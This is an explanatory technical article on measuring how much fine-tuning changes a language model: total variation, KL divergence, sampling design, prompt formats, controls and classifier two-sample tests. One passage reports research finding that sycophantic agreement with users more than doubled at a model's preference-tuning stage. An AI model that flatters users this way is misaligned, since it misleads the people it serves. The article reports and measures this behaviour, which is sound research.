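# Measuring how much fine-tuning changed a language model by telling its outputs from the base model's

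## What it means to say that fine-tuning changed a model

Fine-tuning is further training that turns a general text predictor into something more specific, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent. Developers, auditors and researchers often want to know how much that training changed the model. One way to find out is to collect texts from the model before and after fine-tuning, mix them, and see how often a judge (usually another program) can tell which version wrote each text. A judge that does no better than guessing has found no difference between the versions, while one that is almost always right shows that their writing differs in some way. This method measures distinguishability, which is how well the best available judge can tell which of two models produced a text.

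### Base models and post-training

A base model is a network pretrained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, puts it this way: "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which a base model and a tuned model made from it both receive the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush, but nearly everything after the name differs. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and some calendar facts about 2009. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

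Post-training covers all the training between those two models, and it usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which of two responses is better, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a maths answer or code that must pass tests. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used roughly a million examples for SFT, a million preference pairs, and ten thousand prompts for the final stage.

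Fine-tuning recipes vary. DeepSeek R1 went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, then more reinforcement learning. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and distil them into one. "The tuned model" could therefore be any of several checkpoints, and a measured distance means little unless we know which two checkpoints it compares.

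### A model as a distribution over texts

For any given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and the outputs people read are samples from it. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1.

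The following definitions all use the same invented example. The prompt is "The film was", and only three next words are possible.

| Next word | Base model | Tuned model | Gap | Tuned ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 1.60 |
| long | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| dreadful | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.25 |

The last column is the density ratio, the probability one model gives a text divided by the probability the other gives it. Most of the measures below average either the gaps or the ratios, in different ways.

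### Outputs, weights and behaviour

Someone who says that fine-tuning changed a model may mean its outputs, its weights or its behaviour on tasks that matter, and a large change in one does not always come with a large change in the others.

Almost any training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, but the size of that change does not determine how much the outputs change. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight files but not what the model writes. Outputs can also differ when the weights are identical. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran one small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same weights on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. They compared 500-token continuations of a single prompt, a request for a story about a robot learning to paint.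 The two output distributions were an estimated 0.586 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which would let an ideal judge identify the serving program from one story about 79% of the time. Small numerical differences had accumulated over the 500 tokens, and about half of the distance came from stories containing a token that one program had excluded because it fell outside the 20 most likely. When they rescored the same stories in batches of other sizes, the estimate fell to 0.363 and 0.423. Such distances depend on the prompt and the serving set-up as well as the model, so a comparison of base and tuned models has to hold both fixed.

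Most people ultimately care about a model's behaviour, such as whether it gets a sum right, refuses a dangerous request, or flatters the user. Behaviour depends on the outputs only through some score applied to them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked one such score, the rate of sycophantic agreement with the user, through the training stages of the open model OLMo 3 7B. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. An accuracy benchmark could easily miss this shift. Price and colleagues point out that two models can be about equally correct while differing substantially in style and token count.

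A distance between output distributions reflects all of these changes but does not weight them by importance. If the tuned model starts every reply with "Certainly", a judge can tell the two models apart almost perfectly, although the change is trivial. If the tuned model instead gives one catastrophic answer in a thousand replies and is otherwise unchanged, the distance is only about 0.001.

### Total variation and the best possible judge

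The scale from 0 to 1 in the serving experiment is total variation distance, or TV. Write B(x) for the probability the base model gives to text x, and T(x) for the tuned model's. Add up the absolute gaps over all possible texts and halve the total:

TV = ½ Σ |T(x) − B(x)|

For the three words, this is ½ × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each shift in probability twice, once as a gain for one word and once as a loss for another. Here, 0.30 of the probability moved to "good", with 0.15 coming from each of the other two words.

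TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of texts. If TV on a prompt is 0.30, the frequency of any yes-or-no property of the response, such as being correct or rude, can differ by at most 30 percentage points between the models. A small TV therefore means that no behaviour changed much on that prompt, but a large TV does not guarantee that any particular behaviour changed.

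The link to judging takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of texts from the two models, shuffled, and knows both distributions exactly. Given a text x, the best policy is to name whichever model gives x the higher probability. Since half the texts come from each model, the judge is right with probability

½ Σ max(T(x), B(x))

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Summed over all texts, the averages come to 1 and the half-gaps come to TV. Hence

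best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

With a TV of 0.30, the ideal judge is right 65% of the time. In the example, it answers "tuned" when it sees "good" and "base" otherwise, which is right for 80% of the tuned model's words and 50% of the base model's, an average of 65%.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the same limit for detectors of AI-written text, and *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) proves it for text generators that respond to a prompt. The limit comes from the overlap between the two distributions, so no algorithm can exceed it. An accuracy of 100% requires a TV of 1, which means that no text is possible under both models. At a TV of 0, the judge is right half the time on average.

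Nobody has the ideal judge, because nobody can list all possible texts. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse the usual substitute, which is to train a classifier on some of the labelled samples and measure its accuracy on the rest. That accuracy stays near chance if the two distributions are the same and can rise towards the limit if they differ, though a weak classifier will fall short of it.

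Longer outputs can make the two models much easier to tell apart. Suppose each model made the same three-way choice ten times, independently. A judge who says "tuned" whenever "good" appears seven or more times would be right 85% of the time, compared with 65% for a single word. More text never makes an ideal judge less accurate, as Schnell notes, and in many comparisons it helps so much that TV is close to 1 and no longer distinguishes large changes from very large ones.

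### KL divergence in both directions

The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) has no such ceiling. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over texts from the first of the two models. Going from tuned to base:

KL(tuned‖base) = Σ T(x) log(T(x)/B(x))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the sum in the example is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.15 × 0.693 − 0.05 × 1.386 = 0.203 nats. This can be read as the strength of the evidence from each word: a word drawn from the tuned model multiplies the odds of "tuned" over "base" by a geometric average of about 1.2 (e to the power 0.203).

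The base-to-tuned KL averages over the base model's words and inverts the ratio, which gives −0.5 × 0.470 + 0.3 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.250 nats. The two directions disagree because they weight the same ratios differently. Tuned-to-base is large when the tuned model often writes things the base model would hardly ever write, and base-to-tuned is large when the tuned model has nearly stopped writing things the base model wrote often. In this example, "dreadful" contributes the largest term to base-to-tuned. If the tuned model dropped "dreadful" altogether, with 0.85 on "good" and 0.15 on "long", base-to-tuned would be infinite, while tuned-to-base would be only 0.347 nats and TV would be 0.35. KL is not a distance in the strict sense, because it depends on the direction, though people in the field do say "KL distance". A reported KL figure is hard to use unless the direction is also given.

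Two more properties make KL the default in practice. The first is that the KL between whole texts is the sum of the expected KLs at each token, so it can be built up from next-token probabilities. Ten independent repetitions of the example give 2.03 nats. Price and colleagues explain that TV has no such rule. The second property, which they also cite, is Pinsker's inequality, which says that TV is at most the square root of half the KL. For the example, this bound is 0.32, just above the true 0.30. TV places no similar limit on KL, since two models can be very close in TV and still have an infinite KL.

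### Entropy

Entropy describes a single distribution. It is the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The entropy of the next word is 1.03 nats for the base model and 0.61 nats for the tuned model. This makes the base model as unpredictable as an even choice among 2.8 words, and the tuned model as unpredictable as one among about 1.8.

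A fall in entropy means that the outputs have become less varied, but it doesn't measure how far the fine-tuned model is from the base model. If fine-tuning had only swapped the probabilities that the base model gives to "good" and "long", the entropy would still be 1.03 nats, even though the TV distance between the two models would be 0.20.

### The distance inside preference tuning

One might ask why distance from the starting model deserves so much attention, beyond being convenient to define. Part of the answer is that preference tuning by RLHF explicitly trades it off against reward. Let S be the starting model and r(y) the reward for response y, a score that usually comes from a model trained on human preferences. The training looks for the distribution T that maximises

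average reward under T − β × KL(T‖S)

where β sets the price of each nat of departure. The best T has an exact form, which Lambert derives. Put both terms under one average and the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(T‖T\*), where

T\*(y) = S(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, the maximum is at T = T\*. The ideal tuned model is the starting model with every response's probability multiplied up according to its reward.

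The film example fits this exactly. With the base model as the starting point, β set to 1, and rewards of 1.86, 0.69 and 0 for "good", "long" and "dreadful", the multipliers are 6.4, 2 and 1. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these gives 3.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum of 4 gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. This mixture scores 1.39 on the objective, compared with 1.14 for the base model and 1.16 for always saying "good". Doubling β would keep the tuned model closer to the base model, at about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

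*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It shows that maximising reward without the penalty drives the model into a degenerate distribution, which may help explain why tuned models lose variety. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) aims at the same optimum but trains directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. This is possible because the formula can be rearranged to show that β times the log density ratio between the tuned and starting models equals the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. At the optimum, the ratio that separates the two models' texts therefore also shows what the training rewarded. Real training only approximates that optimum, so in practice the ratio reflects the reward only roughly.

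A training log usually doesn't show the total change, because the S in the formula is usually not the base model. In the early version of RLHF that *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes, the penalty was measured from the pretrained model's distribution. Lambert writes that the reference is now most often the SFT model, and sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the DPO model becomes the reference for the next stage.

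Adding the KLs from each stage doesn't give the KL from the final model to the base, either. Suppose SFT had first moved the probabilities of the three words to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and preference tuning had then moved them to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The KL from the SFT model to the base would be 0.021 nats, and the preference-tuning log would record a KL of 0.099 nats from the final model to the SFT model. These add up to about 0.12 nats, but the KL from the final model to the base is 0.203.

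## Collecting samples that can fairly be compared

A careless choice of prompts or sampling settings can produce a large distance that has little to do with training. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that told the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B apart with 96.8% accuracy. But in their general set-up, the base models continued passages of web text at a moderate temperature with a repetition penalty, while the tuned models answered chat requests and always chose the most likely token. If the 96.8% comes from samples drawn this way, some of it reflects the different prompts and settings, and we can't tell how much from the figure alone.

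### Choosing prompts

The prompts are usually either the openings of human-written documents or requests like those people send to assistants. Openings suit both models, since any base model can continue a document, but they rarely lead to refusals, advice or flattery. Requests do, but a base model may respond to a question by writing more questions.

The choice affects what a test can detect. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether 31 commercial services were running Meta's Llama models as published. One company's Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages and failed on coding problems and chat requests. (The failing tests also used outputs of 250 tokens rather than 50, so the prompts may not explain all of the difference.)

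Prompts that appeared in the training data also cause a problem, because the tuned model may be reciting memorized text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for runs of 13 tokens shared between OLMo 3's post-training data and 15 test sets. Nine sets had almost no overlap, but the overlap for the coding benchmark HumanEval reached 30%. Dropping such prompts means losing some standard benchmarks, and this check only works if the developer publishes the training data.

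### Choosing the prompt format

Choosing a prompt format is the hardest part of the design. A base model continues plain text, while a tuned model normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, a fixed set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If each model gets its usual format, their outputs may differ because of the template as well as the training. There are three ways to handle this, and each measures something different.

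**Both models can be given the same human-written opening as plain text.** This shows how training changed the way the model continues text. Because the input is identical, any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the weights. However, the tuned model is working outside its normal conditions, and Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* that its writing gets substantially worse.

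**Using the chat template for both models** measures how differently the two sets of weights respond to the input that a chat application sends. The input is again identical, but now the base model is the one given an unfamiliar format, and it may copy boilerplate or ramble. Part of the measured distance then comes from the base model's trouble with the template.

**Sampling each model in its usual format** shows what a person would notice on switching from one model to the other. This is the most realistic comparison, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of format. Anand and colleagues used it for their main results. As a check, they also gave three model pairs the same plain text. AI-text detectors still flagged the tuned models' writing more often than the base models', by 51, 31 and 90 percentage points, so format did not account for the whole gap.

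### What a chat template does to one model

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured the effect of format alone by keeping the weights fixed. They gave five tuned models the same tasks twice, once in the full chat template and once as a bare instruction. On six tasks, such as finishing a story or answering a question, they drew 10 responses to each of 512 prompts. They scored diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of responses to the same prompt (embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together). On three more open-ended tasks, such as "generate a random news item", they drew 1,024 responses, had GPT-4o label the topic or title of each, and computed the entropy of the labels.

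The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Removing the template raised diversity by 22% (Tülu 3) to 71% (Qwen2.5), averaged over the six embedding tasks. The entropy scores are harder to interpret, because the paper's formula caps them at 1 but its table has values above 4.

Yun and colleagues also tried two formats between the full template and the bare instruction. One kept the template's layout but replaced its markers with meaningless ones, and the other used only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Outputs were more diverse with the plain words than with either template, but still much less diverse than with the bare instruction. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it.

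The template affected benchmark scores as well as diversity. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a template and then tested it with and without one. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, it scored 39% with the template and 24% without, while its base model scored 26%. A test of following instructions showed the same pattern, with 31% with the template, 16% without, and 18% for the base model. On coding, the tuned model did worse with the template, scoring 16% compared with 30% without. On some tasks, much of what the training achieved appears only when the template is present, so a comparison on plain text would miss it. The diversity tables include no base models, so they can't be used to work out how much of the gap between base and tuned models is due to format. That would require sampling the tuned model in both formats and measuring the distance between the two sets.

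### Temperature and other decoding settings

Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. It raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities alone, lower values concentrate them on the likeliest tokens, and at the limit of 0 the software always picks the top one (greedy decoding). At a temperature of 0.5, the tuned model in the film example would say "good" 96% of the time instead of 80%, and the base model 66% instead of 50%. The distance between them depends heavily on whether the settings match:

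| Base temperature | Tuned temperature | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |

Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p. With p at 0.9, the tuned model would lose "dreadful" and the base model would keep all three words, so the base-to-tuned KL would be infinite.

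Matched settings are the right choice for studying the effect of training. A temperature of 1 with no cut-offs is best, because the samples then follow the probabilities that the weights define, as KL estimates require. However, these settings produce more incoherent text, especially from the base model. Each model's recommended settings are right for studying what users see, but the measured distance then includes the effect of the settings.

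Karouzos and colleagues checked how much the choice of temperature mattered in their study, which drew 16 responses per prompt from 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints. They sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. This lowered the base model's diversity of meaning by 11% on average and by 32% on one coding task. The first fine-tuning stage of one version lowered diversity by 62%, so temperature can't explain their main result. The 11% may understate the effect of temperature, though, because the recommended settings also include a stricter top-p, which narrows the output.

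### Length and broken text

Tuned and base models often stop at different points, so a classifier can use length to tell them apart without learning anything about the writing. The simplest remedy is to cut every text at the same number of tokens and report lengths separately. TV and KL remain well defined as distances between distributions over, for example, the first 256 tokens, but they no longer capture changes in how responses end. Another option is to keep only texts of similar length, as Anand and colleagues did by requiring each to be within 20% of the human original's length. This discards texts outside that range, which may be the ones that changed most. Asking for a given length works with tuned models but not reliably with base models. When Sun and colleagues asked four tuned models for at most 100 words, their classifier's accuracy at identifying the source fell only from 96.3%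 to 93.0%, so length was not the main signal there.

Before measuring anything, the experimenter should remove end-of-turn markers, any repeated copy of the opening, and the reasoning that some models write before their answer (unless that reasoning is what is being compared), because these give away which model wrote a sample.

Base models also produce degenerate text, such as endless loops, copied menus or nothing at all. Leaving this text in makes the models easy to tell apart for an uninteresting reason, but removing it changes the distribution by a known amount. If a filter removes 15% of the base model's texts, the filtered distribution is at a TV distance of 0.15 from the original, so filtering alone could change the measured distance by that much. It is best to choose the filtering rule in advance, apply it to both models, and report the result with and without it. A repetition penalty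 during sampling is harder to account for because it alters probabilities throughout the text.

### Splitting the data by prompt

All responses to a prompt, from both models, should go in the same set, either the classifier's training set or its test set. Otherwise the classifier can memorise how the tuned model answers a particular question and then be tested on nearly the same answer. This is a risk because a tuned model's responses to the same prompt can be very similar. By one measure Karouzos and colleagues used, 16 responses from their final reasoning model to a GSM8K problem amounted to about 1.3 distinct ones.

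For the same reason, a thousand responses to ten prompts contain much less information than one response to each of a thousand prompts. Splitting by prompt leaves fewer prompts for training, but the accuracy then measures how well the classifier does on prompts it hasn't seen.

### Controls

The most important number to compare a distance with is the noise floor, the score a measure gives when both sets of samples come from the same model. It is rarely zero. If we draw 100 words from the base model in the film example, then draw another 100, the two sets of frequencies will differ by a TV of about 0.08 on average, although the true distance is 0. We can find the floor by sampling one model twice with different random seeds and running the whole analysis on the two sets.

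Gao and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times to learn how large a score chance alone produces. They also describe the permutation test, which pools the two models' samples, shuffles the labels and recomputes the score many times. This test needs no extra text but may miss more real differences.

Other controls show how the measure responds to changes that most people would call small:

- **The same model with other decoding settings.** Sun and colleagues' classifier barely beat chance on pairs of such samples, with at most 59.6% accuracy.
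- **A quantized copy**, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. This also gives a useful reference point for KL. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with 10 samples each and compared responses token by token. Across quantized and watermarked copies, their test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a real difference about three times in four. It was much weaker on 16-bit copies, the mildest form of quantization they tried.
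- **A small fine-tune of known size.** Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples at a very low learning rate. After 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

A sensitive method will detect almost any fine-tuning, so we learn little from finding that the models differ until we know how far the score is above these controls.

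### A complete sampling plan

To compare an 8-billion-parameter base model with its tuned version, for example, a researcher could collect 2,000 openings of about 100 tokens from human-written documents, 400 from each of five genres, excluding any that overlap with known training data. Of these prompts, 1,400 would go in the training set, 200 in a validation set for choosing the classifier's settings, and 400 in the test set. The model receives only the opening in the plain format, while the template in the chat format also contains an instruction to continue the passage and write nothing else.

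Draw 8 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, with no top-p or other cut-off, using the same serving software throughout. Cut each at 256 tokens, strip the giveaways, and flag degenerate text by a fixed rule. Each set then has 16,000 texts, of which 11,200 are for training, slightly more than the 10,000 or so at which Sun and colleagues' accuracy levelled off. Nine sets, or at most 37 million tokens, cover all these comparisons:

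| First set | Second set | What the distance reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain | Base, plain, new seed | Noise |
| Tuned, chat | Tuned, chat, new seed | Noise |
| Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Training, seen on plain text |
| Base, chat | Tuned, chat | Training, seen on chat input |
| Base, plain | Tuned, chat | Training and format together |
| Tuned, plain | Tuned, chat | Format |
| Tuned, chat | Tuned, chat, temperature 0.7 | Decoding |
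| Tuned, chat | 4-bit copy, chat | Quantization |
| Tuned, chat | Copy fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, chat | A known small change |

These prompts will reveal little about refusals or advice. A study concerned with those should add a second set of prompts made up of user requests and analyse it separately. On a smaller budget, it is better to reduce the number of responses per prompt before the number of prompts. Testing only whether two models differ takes far fewer responses. Gao and colleagues used 250 texts per model for this, but drew ten times as many to estimate the size of a difference.

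## Training a classifier to tell the two models apart

The usual way to compare the collected samples is a classifier two-sample test, which scores a trained classifier on texts it has not seen. The test checks whether the two samples, one set of texts from each model, could have come from the same distribution. An accuracy of 97% on new texts clearly means that the models write differently, but 53% could be luck, so the test includes a calculation of how likely guessing alone would be to score at least that high.

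### The test in five steps

Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out the procedure for any kind of data. For a base model and a tuned model, it goes as follows:

1. Pool the texts, and label each one 0 if the base model wrote it and 1 if the tuned model did.
2. Split the pool into a training set and a held-out test set, keeping all responses to a prompt together.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that a text came from the tuned model.
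4. Run the classifier on the test set, counting its answer as "tuned" when the probability is above one half and "base" otherwise. The share of right answers is the accuracy.
5. Work out how often chance alone would give an accuracy at least that high. If the answer is "rarely", conclude that the models differ.

If the two models are identical, the labels carry no information, and each answer on a held-out text is right with probability ½. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, every score is exactly ½ away from the mean of ½, so the variance of a score (its average squared distance from the mean) is ¼. The accuracy is the average of n independent scores, so it has a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/(4n). For large n, it closely follows a normal curve. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 1/(2√n), which gives the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

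A classifier that gets 53% right on 1,000 held-out texts has an accuracy 0.03 above one half. Under random guessing, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1/(2√1000), or 0.0158, so the result is z = 0.03/0.0158 = 1.90 standard deviations above chance. A normal variable lands at least that far above its mean about 3% of the time. This is the one-sided p-value, which is used because only accuracies above one half count as evidence of a difference. By the common 5% threshold the models differ, but the evidence is weak because about one in 35 comparisons of a model with itself would give an accuracy at least this high.

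A test can also miss a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula for its power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists:

power = Φ((ε√n − z\*/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy lies above ½, z\* is 1.645 for a 5% threshold, and Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable falls below the point x standard deviations above its mean. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 53%, the numbers are:

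| Held-out texts | Accuracy needed at the 5% threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 60% |
| 6,400 | 51.0% | over 99% |

The last row matches the sampling plan above, in which each model gives 8 responses to each of 400 test prompts. With that many texts, an accuracy of 53% would have a p-value below one in a million, even though the classifier would still be wrong almost half the time. A small p-value therefore shows that the two models' outputs differ, but it doesn't measure how much.

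Moving texts from the training set to the test set makes the test more precise but leaves the classifier less to learn from, which can lower its true accuracy. Flexible classifiers need more training text, while simple ones miss subtler patterns. The classifier has to be chosen using only the training and validation texts, because someone who tries twenty classifiers on the test set and reports the best one may well find a statistically significant difference even when the two models are identical.

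The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the held-out texts are independent, but eight responses to one prompt are not. The test is still valid as long as both models answered every prompt equally often. For example, a classifier that attributes any text mentioning sourdough to the tuned model will be right about that model's eight texts on sourdough and wrong about the base model's eight, so its accuracy on that prompt is still one half. The dependence does affect the margin of error around an accuracy such as 75%, because the classifier may do much better on some prompts than on others. The remedy is to draw whole prompts from the test set at random, with replacement, recompute the accuracy, repeat this at least a thousand times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

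### Shuffled labels and class probabilities

The permutation test mentioned earlier can replace the normal curve. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, adapt it to classifiers by training a new one after each shuffle of the labels. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one. They used 200 shuffles, which takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large neural network. A faster version keeps the trained classifier fixed and shuffles only the labels of the held-out texts, within each prompt if there are several responses per prompt.

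Shuffling adds little to the coin-toss formula when the score is plain accuracy, but it works for any score, including those that use more of the classifier's output. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero, 2022), accuracy has two weaknesses as a score. It can only use the held-out part of the data, which is a problem when samples are scarce, and it only counts right and wrong answers, which reduces the test's statistical power. A text that the classifier assigns to the tuned model with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with probability 0.99.

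In the film example, with equal numbers of texts from each model, an ideal classifier would give the tuned model a probability of 0.62 on "good", 0.33 on "long" and 0.20 on "dreadful". The corresponding odds are 1.6, 0.5 and 0.25, which are the density ratios in the table from the first section. Cai, Goggin and Jiang average the logarithm of these odds over the texts from one model. They prove that if the probabilities were exact, no other test could have more power. Real classifiers only estimate the probabilities. Even so, in simulations where two sets of 100-dimensional points had slightly different averages, each test on probabilities beat the accuracy test built on the same type of classifier.

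The extra statistical power is useful for a light fine-tune, where the classifier's accuracy may be only 51% or 52%. For a base model and a chat model, accuracy is usually so far above chance that any reasonable test will detect the difference.

### What the classifier picks up on

A classifier uses any difference that separates the training texts, whether or not it matters to the comparison. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested image generators, classifiers working directly on pixels separated real photographs from generated ones almost perfectly, regardless of how good the images looked, because the generators left a checkerboard-like pattern. Lopez-Paz and Oquab then passed all the images through a network trained on natural photographs and gave the classifier that network's features instead, so that the test would respond to what natural images have in common.

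A stray end-of-turn marker could have the same effect on text. To guard against this, researchers can read the held-out texts on which the classifier was most confident. They can also train a second, much simpler classifier on word counts, since its weights show which words it relies on, or remove one kind of information from all the texts, train again, and see how far the accuracy falls.

Sun and colleagues did this last check thoroughly. Their main classifier was LLM2vec, a language model adapted to produce embeddings, with an added output layer. They fine-tuned it on the first 512 tokens of 10,000 texts per model and tested it on 1,000 more from each. In one task, it had to identify which of four tuned models of similar size (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) wrote a text, and in another it had to do the same for their four base models. Random guessing would be right 25%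 of the time.

| What the classifier receives | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, no punctuation or formatting | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only (headers, lists, bold and so on) | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 92.7% | 74.0% |
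| One-paragraph summary | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Much of the signal is in word choice, since scrambling the word order lowers the classifier's accuracy on the tuned models by only about five points. The first token of a response was enough to identify the tuned model about half the time. Formatting alone is a strong clue for tuned models but a weak one for base models, which mostly write plain text. Sun and colleagues take the results on paraphrases and translations as evidence that the models also differ in what they write about. That is plausible, but a paraphrase also tends to keep the order of the points and the level of detail. Summaries remove more of both, and accuracy drops by nearly 40 points but stays well above chance.

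The accuracy also depends on the classifier. Four older models (ELMo, BERT, T5 and GPT-2) identified the tuned models 90% to 92% of the time, not far behind LLM2vec. On the base models, their accuracy was only 66% to 80%, compared with 87.3% for LLM2vec. A weak classifier is therefore good enough for obvious differences but can badly understate subtle ones. Logistic regression on the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 83.7% on the tuned models, ten points below LLM2vec on the same stripped text.

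A classifier trained on responses to UltraChat, a collection of mostly synthetic chat requests, was still 90% to 99% accurate on responses to three other prompt collections, two of them made up of real users' conversations. Asking the tuned models for plain text without lists or bold type lowered the accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%.

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of tuned Qwen2.5 model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% by chance. For pairs of sizes, it ranged from 63.1% (14 and 32 billion) to 85.5% (14 and 72 billion). The 59.6% mentioned earlier, for samples that differ only in decoding method, is low but too high to be luck. If those tests also used 1,000 held-out texts per method, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so 59.6% is more than eight standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance.

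### How much of the 96.8% comes from training

The 96.8% accuracy in telling the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B apart comes closest to measuring how much fine-tuning changes a model, but the two versions may have received different prompts. Sun and colleagues don't mention a separate set of prompts for this comparison in their main text or appendix. If they followed their general procedure, a classifier could score highly just by learning to separate web articles from answers to requests, even if a single model had written both.

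Any difference in decoding settings probably contributed less, since classifiers scored low at telling decoding methods apart. However, that experiment used a tuned Llama model and no repetition penalty.

But training alone can produce an accuracy this high. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy at separating them fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. In these experiments, how recognisable the outputs were depended more on the fine-tuning data than on the base model.

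The 96.8% accuracy is therefore plausibly an effect of fine-tuning, but the experiment can't establish that. Training a classifier to tell apart the tuned model's outputs on the two kinds of prompt would show how much of that accuracy the difference in prompts can produce alone.

### More training text, higher accuracy

Accuracy can keep rising beyond about 10,000 training texts per model, where it levelled off for Sun and colleagues. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on up to a million texts from each of six base models of about 7 billion parameters. All six models continued the same 50-character web-page openings, sampling with no temperature change or cut-off. Each tenfold increase in training text raised the accuracy of a neural classifier, DeBERTaV3, by roughly the same number of percentage points. It reached 85.0% at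 a million texts per model, where chance is 16.7%. A classifier that used only token frequencies reached 49.2%.

Several differences could explain why one curve flattened and the other kept rising. Sun and colleagues used a stronger classifier, kept the number of training steps fixed as they added text, and sampled their base models at a lower temperature, which may make each model's outputs more regular. Accuracy is only meaningful alongside the classifier and the amount of text that produced it, so two fine-tunes should be ranked only if they were tested with the same classifier and the same number of training texts. It also helps to train the classifier on a quarter, a half and all of the available texts, because if accuracy is still rising at the end, the models are easier to tell apart than the final figure suggests.

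Suzuki and colleagues also asked how little two models have to differ before a classifier notices. They trained small models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, compared them three at a time, and measured how often a classifier picked the right one, with 33.3% as chance:

| What differed between the three models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters) | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 49.4% |
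| Random seed (starting weights and data order) | 46.1% |
| Starting weights only | 39.9% |
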